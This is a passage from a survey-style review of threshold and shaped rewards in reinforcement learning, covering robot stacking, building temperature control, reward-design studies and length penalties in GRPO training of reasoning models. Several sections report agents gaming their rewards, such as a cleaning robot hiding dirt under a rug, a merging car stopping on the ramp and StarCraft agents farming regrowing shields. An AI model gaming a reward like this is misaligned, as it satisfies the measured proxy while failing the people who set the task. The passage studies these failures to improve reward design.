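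A policy that imitates successful attempts can learn to gamble, and more data doesn't correct this. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data came from a policy that chose both equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. A policy that imitates those attempts gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however many attempts it learns from. A model trained this way in the paper averaged −0.02, while always choosing the safe action would have earned 1.

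*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average. The danger depends on chance in the environment, because in a deterministic task, repeating the actions that succeeded once will succeed again. Paster and colleagues point out that most of the usual benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the flaw. Writing text is also deterministic in this sense, because each chosen word is added to the text so far, but a noisy grader can still introduce luck.

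One way to remove the effect of luck, used by Paster and colleagues, is to group attempts by what the agent did, ignoring chance events, and label each attempt with its group's average return. Their method earned the full return of 1 in the gambling game and raised the score on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81 out of a possible 1.

Russo's alternative keeps the pass/fail label but makes it random. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the designer labels an attempt with a return of 0.7 a success with probability 0.7. This is the same as drawing a new random cut-off between 0 and 1 for every attempt. An action's success rate then equals its average return, so the gamble no longer gains from its variance. In the example with 100 actions, one round of imitation raises the good action's share from 1% to 1.8%. A well-chosen cut-off of 0.8 raises it faster, but the designer would have to know where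 the cut-off starts to do harm.

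## Threshold rewards in robots, buildings and simulated tasks

Most accounts of threshold rewards in working systems are case reports, in which engineers describe one reward and how the agent behaved. A case report shows that a behaviour can happen, but it can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effects of the rest of the set-up. To separate them, researchers have to train the same learner on the same task with and without the threshold. Few researchers have done this for robots or building control, and those who came close usually changed something else in the reward at the same time.

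### Stacking one brick on another

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At every step, the reward depended on how far the arm had got:

| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
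| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The experiment is best known for a mistake the researchers made while designing this reward. The agent flipped the brick over because, they explain, they had calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". So the choice of reference point was at fault, not the threshold. If the point is on the brick's underside, for instance, turning the brick upside down raises the point without lifting the brick, and a smooth reward for the point's height would encourage this too. A threshold could even prevent the flipping if it were set higher than the point can get while the brick rests on the table. The final reward seems to work this way, since Popov and colleagues note that the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it.

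Another failure did come from the thresholds. The agent held the brick and wouldn't stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and placing the brick takes 10 steps that earn nothing. Holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. A successful stack earns 90 × 1 = 90, and a failed one earns nothing if the agent doesn't recover. Trying to stack is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. A skilled agent would easily succeed that often, but a beginner wouldn't, so it learns to keep holding the brick and never gets the practice it needs.

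In a third failure, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The grasping reward is the same for every grip that lifts the brick, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one that allows stacking.

All three failures are case reports. The researchers also ran a controlled comparison of four rewards, with ten agents for each:

| Reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
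| Stacking only | Nothing |
| Stacking and lifting | To lift the brick, very slowly |
| Stacking, lifting and reaching | To lift the brick sooner, but not to stack it |
| The same, plus smooth terms for distance | To stack the bricks |

One of the smooth terms rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick. The other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place on top of the second brick. The last reward added both a slope and a new stage between lifting and stacking, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

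The researchers also solved the task without a smoother reward, by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller. With those starts, every agent learned the task within a million steps from the reward for stacking alone. The step reward had described the task well enough, but agents that started with both bricks on the table practically never got far enough to receive it.

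### Gates that fix the order of work

Wang (2025), in *Knowledge Capture, Adaptaion and Composition (KCAC)*, studied a similar task in CausalWorld, a collection of simulated tasks for a three-fingered robot. The robot has to put one block on top of another, and the lower block starts in the right place. Apart from a small term for joint speed, the benchmark's original reward has this form:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[d > 0.02]\,A + \mathbf{1}[d < 0.02]\,\big(B + \mathbf{1}[z > z_{\text{goal}}]\,C\big) + G_1 + G_2$$

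$A$ rewards moving the fingers to the lower block and pushing that block to its goal. $B$ rewards reaching the upper block and bringing it to the right height, and $C$ rewards moving it sideways into position. $G_1$ and $G_2$ measure how much each block overlaps its goal, from 0 to 1, and $z$ is the height of the upper block.

Wang's formula defines $d$ as the distance from the fingers to the lower block, but the discussion treats it as the lower block's distance from its goal. The second reading makes more sense because, under the first, the fingers would switch off the reward for reaching the upper block by moving away from the lower one.

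Agents trained on this reward kept the lower block in place and neglected the upper one. Wang attributes this to the gates, because an agent early in training easily knocks the lower block out of position and then earns nothing for handling the upper block until it has put the lower one back. Because of the height condition, the agent also earns nothing for sideways movement until it has lifted the block above its goal, although a curved path would be more efficient.

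Wang removed all three conditions and trained new agents, averaging the results over five runs. The upper block's overlap with its goal, which had stayed at about zero under the old reward, rose substantially. Wang also reports a 40% cut in training time and a 10% higher success rate, but those gains came from training the agents on easier tasks first, and the agents with and without that training both used the new reward.

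The comparison between the two rewards doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because Wang also dropped $A$ and halved the weight of $G_1$. The change in weights alone could have made a difference. Suppose every attempt to move the upper block either succeeds or knocks the lower block away from its goal. Under the old weights, the agent stands to gain 1 per step or lose 1, so an attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time. Under the new weights, it stands to lose only 0.5, so a success rate above one in three is enough. A run that removed only the gates would show how much they contributed.

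Gates like these can also let the agent keep rewards it would normally lose. $A$, $B$ and $C$ reward the agent for reducing a distance and deduct the same amount when the distance grows again, so approaching a block and backing away normally earns nothing overall. If a gate closes before the agent backs away, nothing is deducted and the agent keeps the reward for the approach. Wang's agents apparently didn't discover this, since they ignored the upper block.

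Dharna and colleagues describe agents that exploited a similar asymmetry in a set of battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields grow back, and the reward had no matching deduction when they did. The agents let the shields recover and attacked them again, even when they could have finished off the enemy. This is a case report and, like the example of the bicycle that rode in circles, involves no threshold.

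### Rewarding a comfortable temperature

A controller that heats or cools a space can save energy by letting the temperature drift towards the outside temperature. If every temperature in a comfort band earns the same reward, a perfect optimiser lets the temperature drift to the edge of the band, just as the robot in the second section passes people at exactly 2 m. Three simulation studies trained controllers with differently shaped comfort rewards.

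Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, used a pass/fail band for a car:

$$r = -\mathbf{1}[\,|T-24| > 1\,] - \frac{E}{30{,}000}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature a passenger feels, in °C, and $E$ is mainly the heating or cooling power in watts. Over 200 test scenarios, the learned controller kept the car in the band 67% of the time and used 0.77 kW on average. The best of twelve hand-written controllers kept it there 55% of the time and used 0.88 kW.

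The reward gives no credit for getting closer to the band, so a controller in a freezing car at first gets no feedback that heating helps. It still learned, probably because the training conditions were favourable. Each attempt began at a random temperature between 0 and 50 °C, so some began in or near the band. With a discount factor of 0.99, comfort 100 steps away still counted for over a third of its value. The controller also had little reason to give up on comfort to save energy, because the penalty for one step of discomfort was about the same as for 30 steps of heating at 1 kW.

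Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, used a penalty that is zero between 20 and 26 °C and grows by the same amount for every degree outside that band. In the terms of the first section, this creates a kink at each limit. They trained two algorithms to control eight zones, modelled on houses at a Moroccan research site:

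| Controller | Time with any zone outside the band | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 46.6% | 8,330 kWh |
| PPO | 15.4% | 8,126 kWh |
| SAC | 37.8% | 6,034 kWh |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) includes an entropy bonus of the kind described in the previous section, which Ziadi and colleagues say encourages it to explore near the comfort limits. Judging by their figures, SAC often went well past those limits. In the worst zone, the breaches added up to 10,713 degree-hours. No zone can have been outside the band more than 37.8% of the time during the year covered by the table, so if the total is for the same year, the average breach in that zone was at least 3.2 °C.

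A linear penalty can produce large breaches like this. If each degree past the limit gains more reward from saved energy than it loses to the penalty, drifting further increases the total reward for as long as those rates hold. But PPO had the same reward and breached the limits far less, so the shape of the reward can't explain the difference between the two algorithms.

Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024), in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, controlled a data centre with a recommended range of 18 to 27 °C. They set the target at the midpoint so that the agent would stay as far as possible from the edges. The comfort reward for each of the two zones was

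$$e^{-0.2(T-22.5)^2} - 0.1\max(18-T,\;0) - 0.1\max(T-27,\;0)$$

and the agent lost 1 for every 100 kW of power the centre used. The comfort reward is 1 at 22.5 °C, 0.45 at 24.5 °C and only 0.02 at 27 °C. Suppose that letting a zone warm by one degree saves 5 kW, which is worth 0.05. With a flat band, a perfect optimiser would let the zone warm by 4.5 °C, up to the limit. With this reward, it would stop after about 0.13 °C.

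In a climate it hadn't been trained on, the best version of the controller left the range in 0.0016% of steps, or about a quarter of an hour every two years. It used 1.3% less energy than a conventional controller, which never left the range. If an operator only needs to keep the temperature within the range, though, a target at the midpoint may waste energy, because the agent avoids acceptable temperatures that would take less energy to maintain.

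| Study | Reward inside the band | Reward outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Brusey and colleagues | Flat | Flat, 1 lower |
| Ziadi and colleagues | Flat | Falls with every degree |
| Hagström and colleagues | Highest at the midpoint | Falls with every degree |

The results don't show which shape is best. The studies used different buildings, algorithms and band widths, and none trained the same controller with more than one shape. The car's test was also harder because the car often started far from the band.

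The three studies also don't show temperatures gathering just inside a limit. That behaviour is still a prediction, and in the car the incentive for it is very weak. The model cabin gains or loses about 23 W through its walls for each degree of difference from the outside. Moving from the middle of the band to the edge on a hot day therefore saves about 23 W, which adds 0.0008 to the reward per step, while leaving the band reduces the reward by 1. If staying at the edge raised the chance of leaving the band by even one in a thousand per step, a perfect optimiser would avoid the edge. A real learner might never detect a difference that small.

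### How experts choose reward values

Designers usually set such numbers by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design rewards for a small grid game.

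In the game, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as few of its 200 steps as possible hungry. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These rewards have no numerical cut-off, but the agent collects them at every step, like the hourly bonus for the water tank.

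One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on its way to the food. It earns 2.7 on the walk there, about 10 while eating until thirst returns, and −9 on the walk back to the water. That makes roughly 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while drinking without a break earns 0.3 per step.

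Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants judged the states one at a time like this, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. They consider this the main reason 53% of the final rewards made a wrong policy the best one in at least one layout of the game. One participant explained that an agent would rather collect positive rewards at the water than look for food, but still wrote a reward that had this flaw when the food and water were far apart.

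Designers can easily make the same mistake with thresholds. A designer may reasonably think that holding a brick is a quarter as good as having stacked it, and give it a quarter of the reward. But what the agent learns to do depends on whether it gets more total reward from trying to stack the brick or from holding it for the rest of the attempt.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. The researchers looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

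A larger computer experiment supports this. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this game, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards had a correlation of only 0.07, so a reward that works well in one set-up may fail after a seemingly minor change. The study covers only one simple game, but it is a reason to retest hand-tuned thresholds, such as those in the CERN work, after any change to the training method.

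### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

In most real tasks, nobody can measure exactly how far the proxy reward is from the true objective. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small task where this gap is known. A robot moves around a grid of 25 squares that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry one piece at a time to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor judges each square pass or fail, and a square with covered dirt passes. The proxy reward counts the squares that pass, and the true reward counts the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

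Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, and the other carried it to the bin. Their final proxy rewards were almost the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. A learner is likely to find covering first because it takes one action rather than a whole trip.

Osei then trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a penalty. The penalty was 2 for each piece the agent covered, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out.

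| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces in the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalised agent stopped hiding dirt, but it also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The experiment also used a single layout, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other rooms.

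The exact gap comes from simple accounting. By the end of an episode, every piece of dirt that has raised the proxy reward is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip. If the cost is the number of pieces in the last two groups, then

$$\text{gain in proxy reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

This shows why the penalty should work. Ignoring discounting and shaping, an agent that maximises the proxy gain minus twice the cost also maximises the true reward minus the cost. Detecting every covered and undelivered piece is therefore equivalent to measuring the true objective, which designers often can't do. The formula also guarantees that if the cost is at most $K$, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus $K$, but a robot that does nothing satisfies this too.

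Osei's results don't all fit the formula. Osei gives the penalised agent a cost of 1, which must be a piece it was still carrying, since it covered none, but also says that this agent abandoned no dirt. The two agents ended with the same proxy reward on what should be the same layout, but Osei lists a gain of 2 for one and 3 for the other. The figures would agree if the first agent had picked up a third piece and never delivered it.

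### When more capable agents do worse

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports experiments with nine faulty rewards that the researchers wrote for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of many sizes on each reward. For five of the nine rewards, larger agents achieved a lower true reward, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

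The clearest example is a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second, and slow to 28 if another car merges at 25. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27.9 if the last car merges and 28.6 if it stays on the ramp, although its passengers then never arrive.

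The paper calls these sudden changes phase transitions. They occur at a threshold of capability rather than at a cut-off in the reward. The reward for average speed has no jump, and its formula stays the same as the agents get larger. Plausibly, the higher-reward strategy was always available and only the larger agents found it. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore not good evidence of a step in the reward.

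Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. When the researchers let traffic agents choose their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Similarly, the robot in the second section would pass closer to people if it had better sensors. In *Riverraid*, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

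Greater capability wasn't always harmful. Another *Riverraid* reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger agents generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

These results suggest that designers who use thresholds shouldn't rely on small trial runs. Checking that the proxy and true rewards usually rise together isn't enough either, because in most of the tasks the two were strongly positively correlated even where the agents gamed the reward.

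The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's choices with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They tested three such detectors on five of the faulty rewards. Each detector did well on some of the rewards but scored below 60% on at least one, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

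## Length limits in the training of language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Training usually gives a correct final answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so an answer earns the same after 2,000 tokens of working as after 50. Longer working gives the model more chances to catch a mistake, and the working tends to get longer as training continues. But every token takes time and memory, and many don't help. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, trained models on logic puzzles with and without an extra reward for short answers. By the end of training, the model with the ordinary reward wrote 2,632 tokens per answer and solved 79% of the test puzzles, while the model with the extra reward wrote 535 tokens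 and solved 93%.

Designers therefore often put length into the reward. The simplest way is a fixed limit, which is a threshold reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

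$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is called the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

Suppose a model writes four answers, two correct and two wrong, and the designer sets a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table shows the advantages when there is no limit, when every answer past the limit gets a reward of 0, and when it gets −1 instead.

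| Answer | No limit | 0 past the limit | −1 past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

If answers past the length limit get a reward of 0, training discourages long correct answers exactly as much as wrong ones. If they get −1, training can encourage a short wrong answer if it scores above the group's average. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, used a reward of −1 because about 10% of their model's outputs had become extremely long through repetition. They corrected the side effect by adjusting the advantages so that a wrong answer never gets a positive one and a correct answer never gets a negative one.

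Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose all four answers are wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the designer subtracts a tiny penalty per token. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and they stay the same if the penalty is a hundred times smaller. A penalty far smaller than the reward for a correct answer can therefore determine the whole update when no answer is correct.

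### The main penalties as formulas

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\ell$ be the answer's length, and let $L$ be the limit. Truncation gives no reward past the limit:

$$r = c\cdot\mathbf{1}[\ell \le L]$$

Another design has a band with no penalty, followed by a ramp of width $w$ that reaches the full penalty at the limit. A training method called DAPO uses this form:

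$$r = c - \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\ell-(L-w)}{w}\right)\right)$$

A linear penalty charges for every token, where $M$ is the longest answer the model can write:

$$r = c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{M}$$

A multiplicative rescaling shrinks the reward as the answer gets longer relative to the group's average length $\bar\ell$:

$$r = \frac{c}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

The table applies these formulas with $L = 4{,}000$, $w = 1{,}000$, $M = 8{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.33$ and an average length of 4,000.

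| Answer | Truncation | Band and ramp | Linear | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Correct, 3,900 tokens | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Correct, 4,100 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Correct, 7,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Wrong, 7,000 tokens | 0 | −1 | −0.26 | 0 |

Truncation creates a notch at 4,000 tokens, while the ramp has a kink at each end. The last two rows matter as much as the shape. A model can increase its reward by shortening wrong answers under the ramp and the linear penalty, but not under the other two.

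### Four rewards for keeping to a word limit

Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, compared a step reward with smoother ones, keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, to summarise news articles at a requested length. The English articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the Japanese ones from the XL-Sum collection. Each request asked for a summary of exactly, about, at most or more than a given length, or between two lengths.

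The pass/fail reward gave 1 for meeting the request and 0 otherwise. The plateau reward deducted a point for every word outside the permitted range and was flat inside it. The linear and exponential rewards also fell if a summary was allowed but more than 10% away from the target. For a request of at most 100 words, the rewards are:

| Length of summary | Pass/fail | Plateau | Linear | Exponential |
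|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 1 | 0 | −30 | 0.74 |
| 95 words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 words | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0.90 |

Judged by the average linear score, the exponential reward kept summaries nearest the target in three of the four combinations of model and language, and the linear reward did so in the fourth, Llama in Japanese. But being near the target is different from obeying the limit, as Llama's results for English "at most" requests show. The last two columns are calculated from the study's average scores.

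| Training reward | Requests met | Average words over the limit | Average words below the 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99.0% | 0.1 | 33 |
| Pass/fail | 95.5% | 0.2 | 23 |
| Plateau | 96.5% | 0.1 | 19 |
| Linear | 56.5% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Exponential | 61.5% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The smoother rewards almost eliminated summaries that were much too short, but the model then broke the limit about 40% of the time, because going slightly over loses little reward. The exponential reward, for instance, deducts only 0.01 for a summary of 101 words. Such a reward is much better suited to a newspaper editor who wants roughly 100 words than to a form that rejects anything over 100 words.

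Fujikoshi and Okadome explain the short summaries under the plateau reward as an easy way to earn the full reward. But the untrained model's summaries were even shorter, so the plateau seems to have left an existing tendency partly in place rather than created it.

Over all five kinds of request in English, the plateau reward raised Llama's success rate from 34% to 71%. The exponential reward raised it to 61% and pass/fail to 50%. With Gemma, the exponential reward had the highest success rate in both languages, though in English it led the plateau reward by only 57.4% to 57.1%. Pass/fail training didn't raise either model's success rate in Japanese, probably because a group gives no training signal when all its summaries fall in the same flat region, which happens often with only four summaries per group. For example, the untrained Llama model met an English request for an exact length 0.5%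 of the time, so about 98% of groups would contain no success and produce no update.

The effect on quality was small but mostly negative. Two larger language models graded the summaries out of 20 without knowing the requested length. For Llama in English, exponential training lowered one grader's scores from 17.8 to 17.2 and the other's from 17.2 to 17.1. In Japanese, the summaries shared more wording with the reference summaries after this training, which the researchers count as an improvement, but both graders gave them lower grades.

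Some summaries contained serious errors. Asked for at most 60 words about a fatal rafting accident, the model trained on the exponential reward wrote 56, but it invented the victim's age and claimed that her family was appealing against the verdict, when it was the convicted men who could appeal. None of the four rewards measured accuracy, so a false summary of the right length received the full reward. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

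### Truncation with a better optimiser

Earlier researchers had often found that truncation made models less accurate. In *DLER*, an NVIDIA study, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the optimiser rather than the limit. They trained versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem and truncation at 4,000 tokens. The larger model had averaged 7,747 tokens on the test problems, nearly twice the limit.

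Early in training, the model earned no reward on any of its 16 attempts at about half the problems, mostly because every attempt ran past the limit. Later, it solved about 40% of the problems on all 16 attempts. Neither kind of problem gives GRPO a training signal, so Liu and colleagues discarded them and drew new ones until the batch was full, a procedure called dynamic sampling.

They also changed the normalisation. In GRPO, a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success gets only 1 if half the attempts succeed. Truncation produces many groups with only one or two successes, some of them lucky. The researchers still subtracted each problem's average reward, but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Before this division, the single success counts as 0.94 and a success in the half-successful group as 0.5, so rare successes dominate less. On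 AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, this change alone raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points at a similar length.

The third change was to clipping, a rule that stops an update from raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion. The researchers raised this limit from the usual 20% to 28%. The rule had mostly affected rare tokens such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. At 20%, the model's choices became too uniform for it to keep exploring.

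| Model | Average length before | Average length after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10,499 | 2,466 | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7,747 | 2,405 | 55.4% | 55.6% |

Length fell by 77% and 69%, and accuracy rose on all five test sets for both models. The smaller model could now write 128 answers in parallel in 52 seconds, less than the 59 seconds the original needed for one.

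In a run with the other two changes but without dynamic sampling, the average length settled near 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Liu and colleagues say that the model had overfitted to easy problems with short answers, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a problem on which every attempt earns 1 produces no update. Some gap between the average and the limit is also normal, since easy problems need fewer tokens and a model that can't control its length exactly needs a safety margin. With dynamic sampling, the average in training fell and then rose again, but part of that rise may be due to removing easy problems from the batch. On the test sets, the finished 7-billion-parameter model still averaged only 2,405 tokens.

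The method was less successful on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, its average response length fell by more than half, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers suspect that the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest of the training changes, scaled down, to the original model.

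### Does the optimiser matter more than the penalty?

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with three more elaborate length penalties and the same improved optimiser. The penalties balanced length and accuracy differently, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. They conclude that the optimiser matters more than the shape of the penalty. Truncation also needed the least computation during training, because the model can stop generating text at the limit.

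A later retest by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, partly supports them. The smaller truncation-trained model beat its original version on all four test sets. The larger one did better on the two easier sets but worse on the harder ones, scoring 49.5% against 52.4% on AIME 2024 and 35.6% against 39.4% on AIME 2025. Each of these harder sets has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to about one problem per set, but they cast doubt on the claim that truncation does not reduce the larger model's accuracy.

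The claim looks weaker when the optimiser stays the same and the penalty varies more widely. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison in several settings. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Length reward | Average score | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Linear, also applied to wrong answers | 0% | 9 |
| S-shaped, for correct answers only | 35.5% | 1,537 |
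| Penalty for correct answers past a limit | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Penalty-free band, for correct answers only | 48.0% | 1,700 |

The developers of the Kimi models introduced the linear reward and used it only after a period of ordinary training. When it was applied from the start, it destroyed the model's ability to solve problems. On logic puzzles, Yuan and colleagues tried weights from 1 down to 0.01 and found that answers still collapsed to very short ones.

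The researchers designed the band in the last row themselves. All correct answers within 100 tokens of the shortest correct one earn the same length reward of 0.5, and longer ones earn less. The edge of the band is a notch, so if correct answers range from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, one of 1,100 earns 0.5 and one of 1,101 earns about 0.4. On the logic puzzles, removing the band made answers shorter and less accurate, while widths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked well. The flat region was useful here because it left the model free to try different ways of solving a problem.

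The design also switches the length reward off whenever accuracy in a batch falls more than a few points below its previous best, so the results can't be attributed to the band alone. Still, the scores in the table range from 0% to 48% with the same optimiser. Liu and colleagues' conclusion probably holds among reasonable penalties, but a good optimiser isn't known to make up for a bad penalty.

### Collapse under smooth penalties

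Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026) studied these collapses in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They trained it for 1,200 steps with different length rewards and the same GRPO settings. All eight runs they classify as having a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed. The table shows some of their results on 500 mathematics problems.

| Length reward | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
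|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Linear penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, weight 0.01 on wrong ones | 65.8% | 901 |
| Bonus for short correct answers only, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same, another random seed | 59.6% | 591 |

The researchers' explanation starts with groups in which every answer is wrong. The rewards in such a group differ only because of length, and GRPO turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized update. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below 3.9, so the researchers are wrong to say that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more similar. The ratio of the advantage to the difference in reward that caused it does grow without limit.

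Other details also count against wrong answers as the main cause. One of the collapsed methods gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 whatever its length, so it doesn't directly favor shorter wrong answers. The formula printed for the runs with small weights deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The run with the worst final accuracy in the table applied no length penalty to wrong answers.

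Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, saw the same thing in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Their smooth penalty applied only to correct answers, but accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. By the end, answers were a tenth of their original length and average accuracy had dropped from 81.9% to 68.5%. Earlier in training, the model had kept its original accuracy with answers 55% as long, so stopping then would have avoided the loss. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, a 2026 paper, also reports that explicit length penalties led to truncated and incorrect answers.

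These collapses look more like failed learning than gaming. Judging by its test results, the model trained with the linear penalty in the table had a reward of roughly 0.68 before training, 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 at the end. Training therefore reached a policy with a higher reward and then lost it. A penalty relative to the group's average can have this effect because each answer gains by being shorter than the others, but the group gains nothing when all the answers get shorter.

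Lee and colleagues suggest that threshold penalties are immune, because the reward is flat almost everywhere. They count threshold runs among their stable ones but give no individual results for them. The example with a reward of −1 past the limit shows that a threshold can still favour wrong answers because they are short. But once all the answers are within the limit, a threshold no longer favours shorter ones, whereas a smooth penalty still does.

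The remedies in these studies also use thresholds, but for accuracy. Dai and colleagues penalised length only for the 20% of problems in each batch that the model solved most reliably. Their model averaged 83.4% accuracy at 53% of the original length. Lee and colleagues reduced the weight on length when accuracy fell by 2 points or more and raised it slowly otherwise. Their model kept 88.4% accuracy with 62% fewer tokens, although its accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

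### Shortcuts under additive penalties

A smooth penalty can also make the wrong policy the best one. Suppose a model needs 6,000 tokens of working to have a 20% chance of solving a hard problem. Under the linear formula above, the attempt earns 0.2 on average but incurs a penalty of 0.225, so a perfect optimiser would give up at once. Truncation at 8,000 tokens doesn't have this effect, because a failed attempt earns 0, the same as no attempt.

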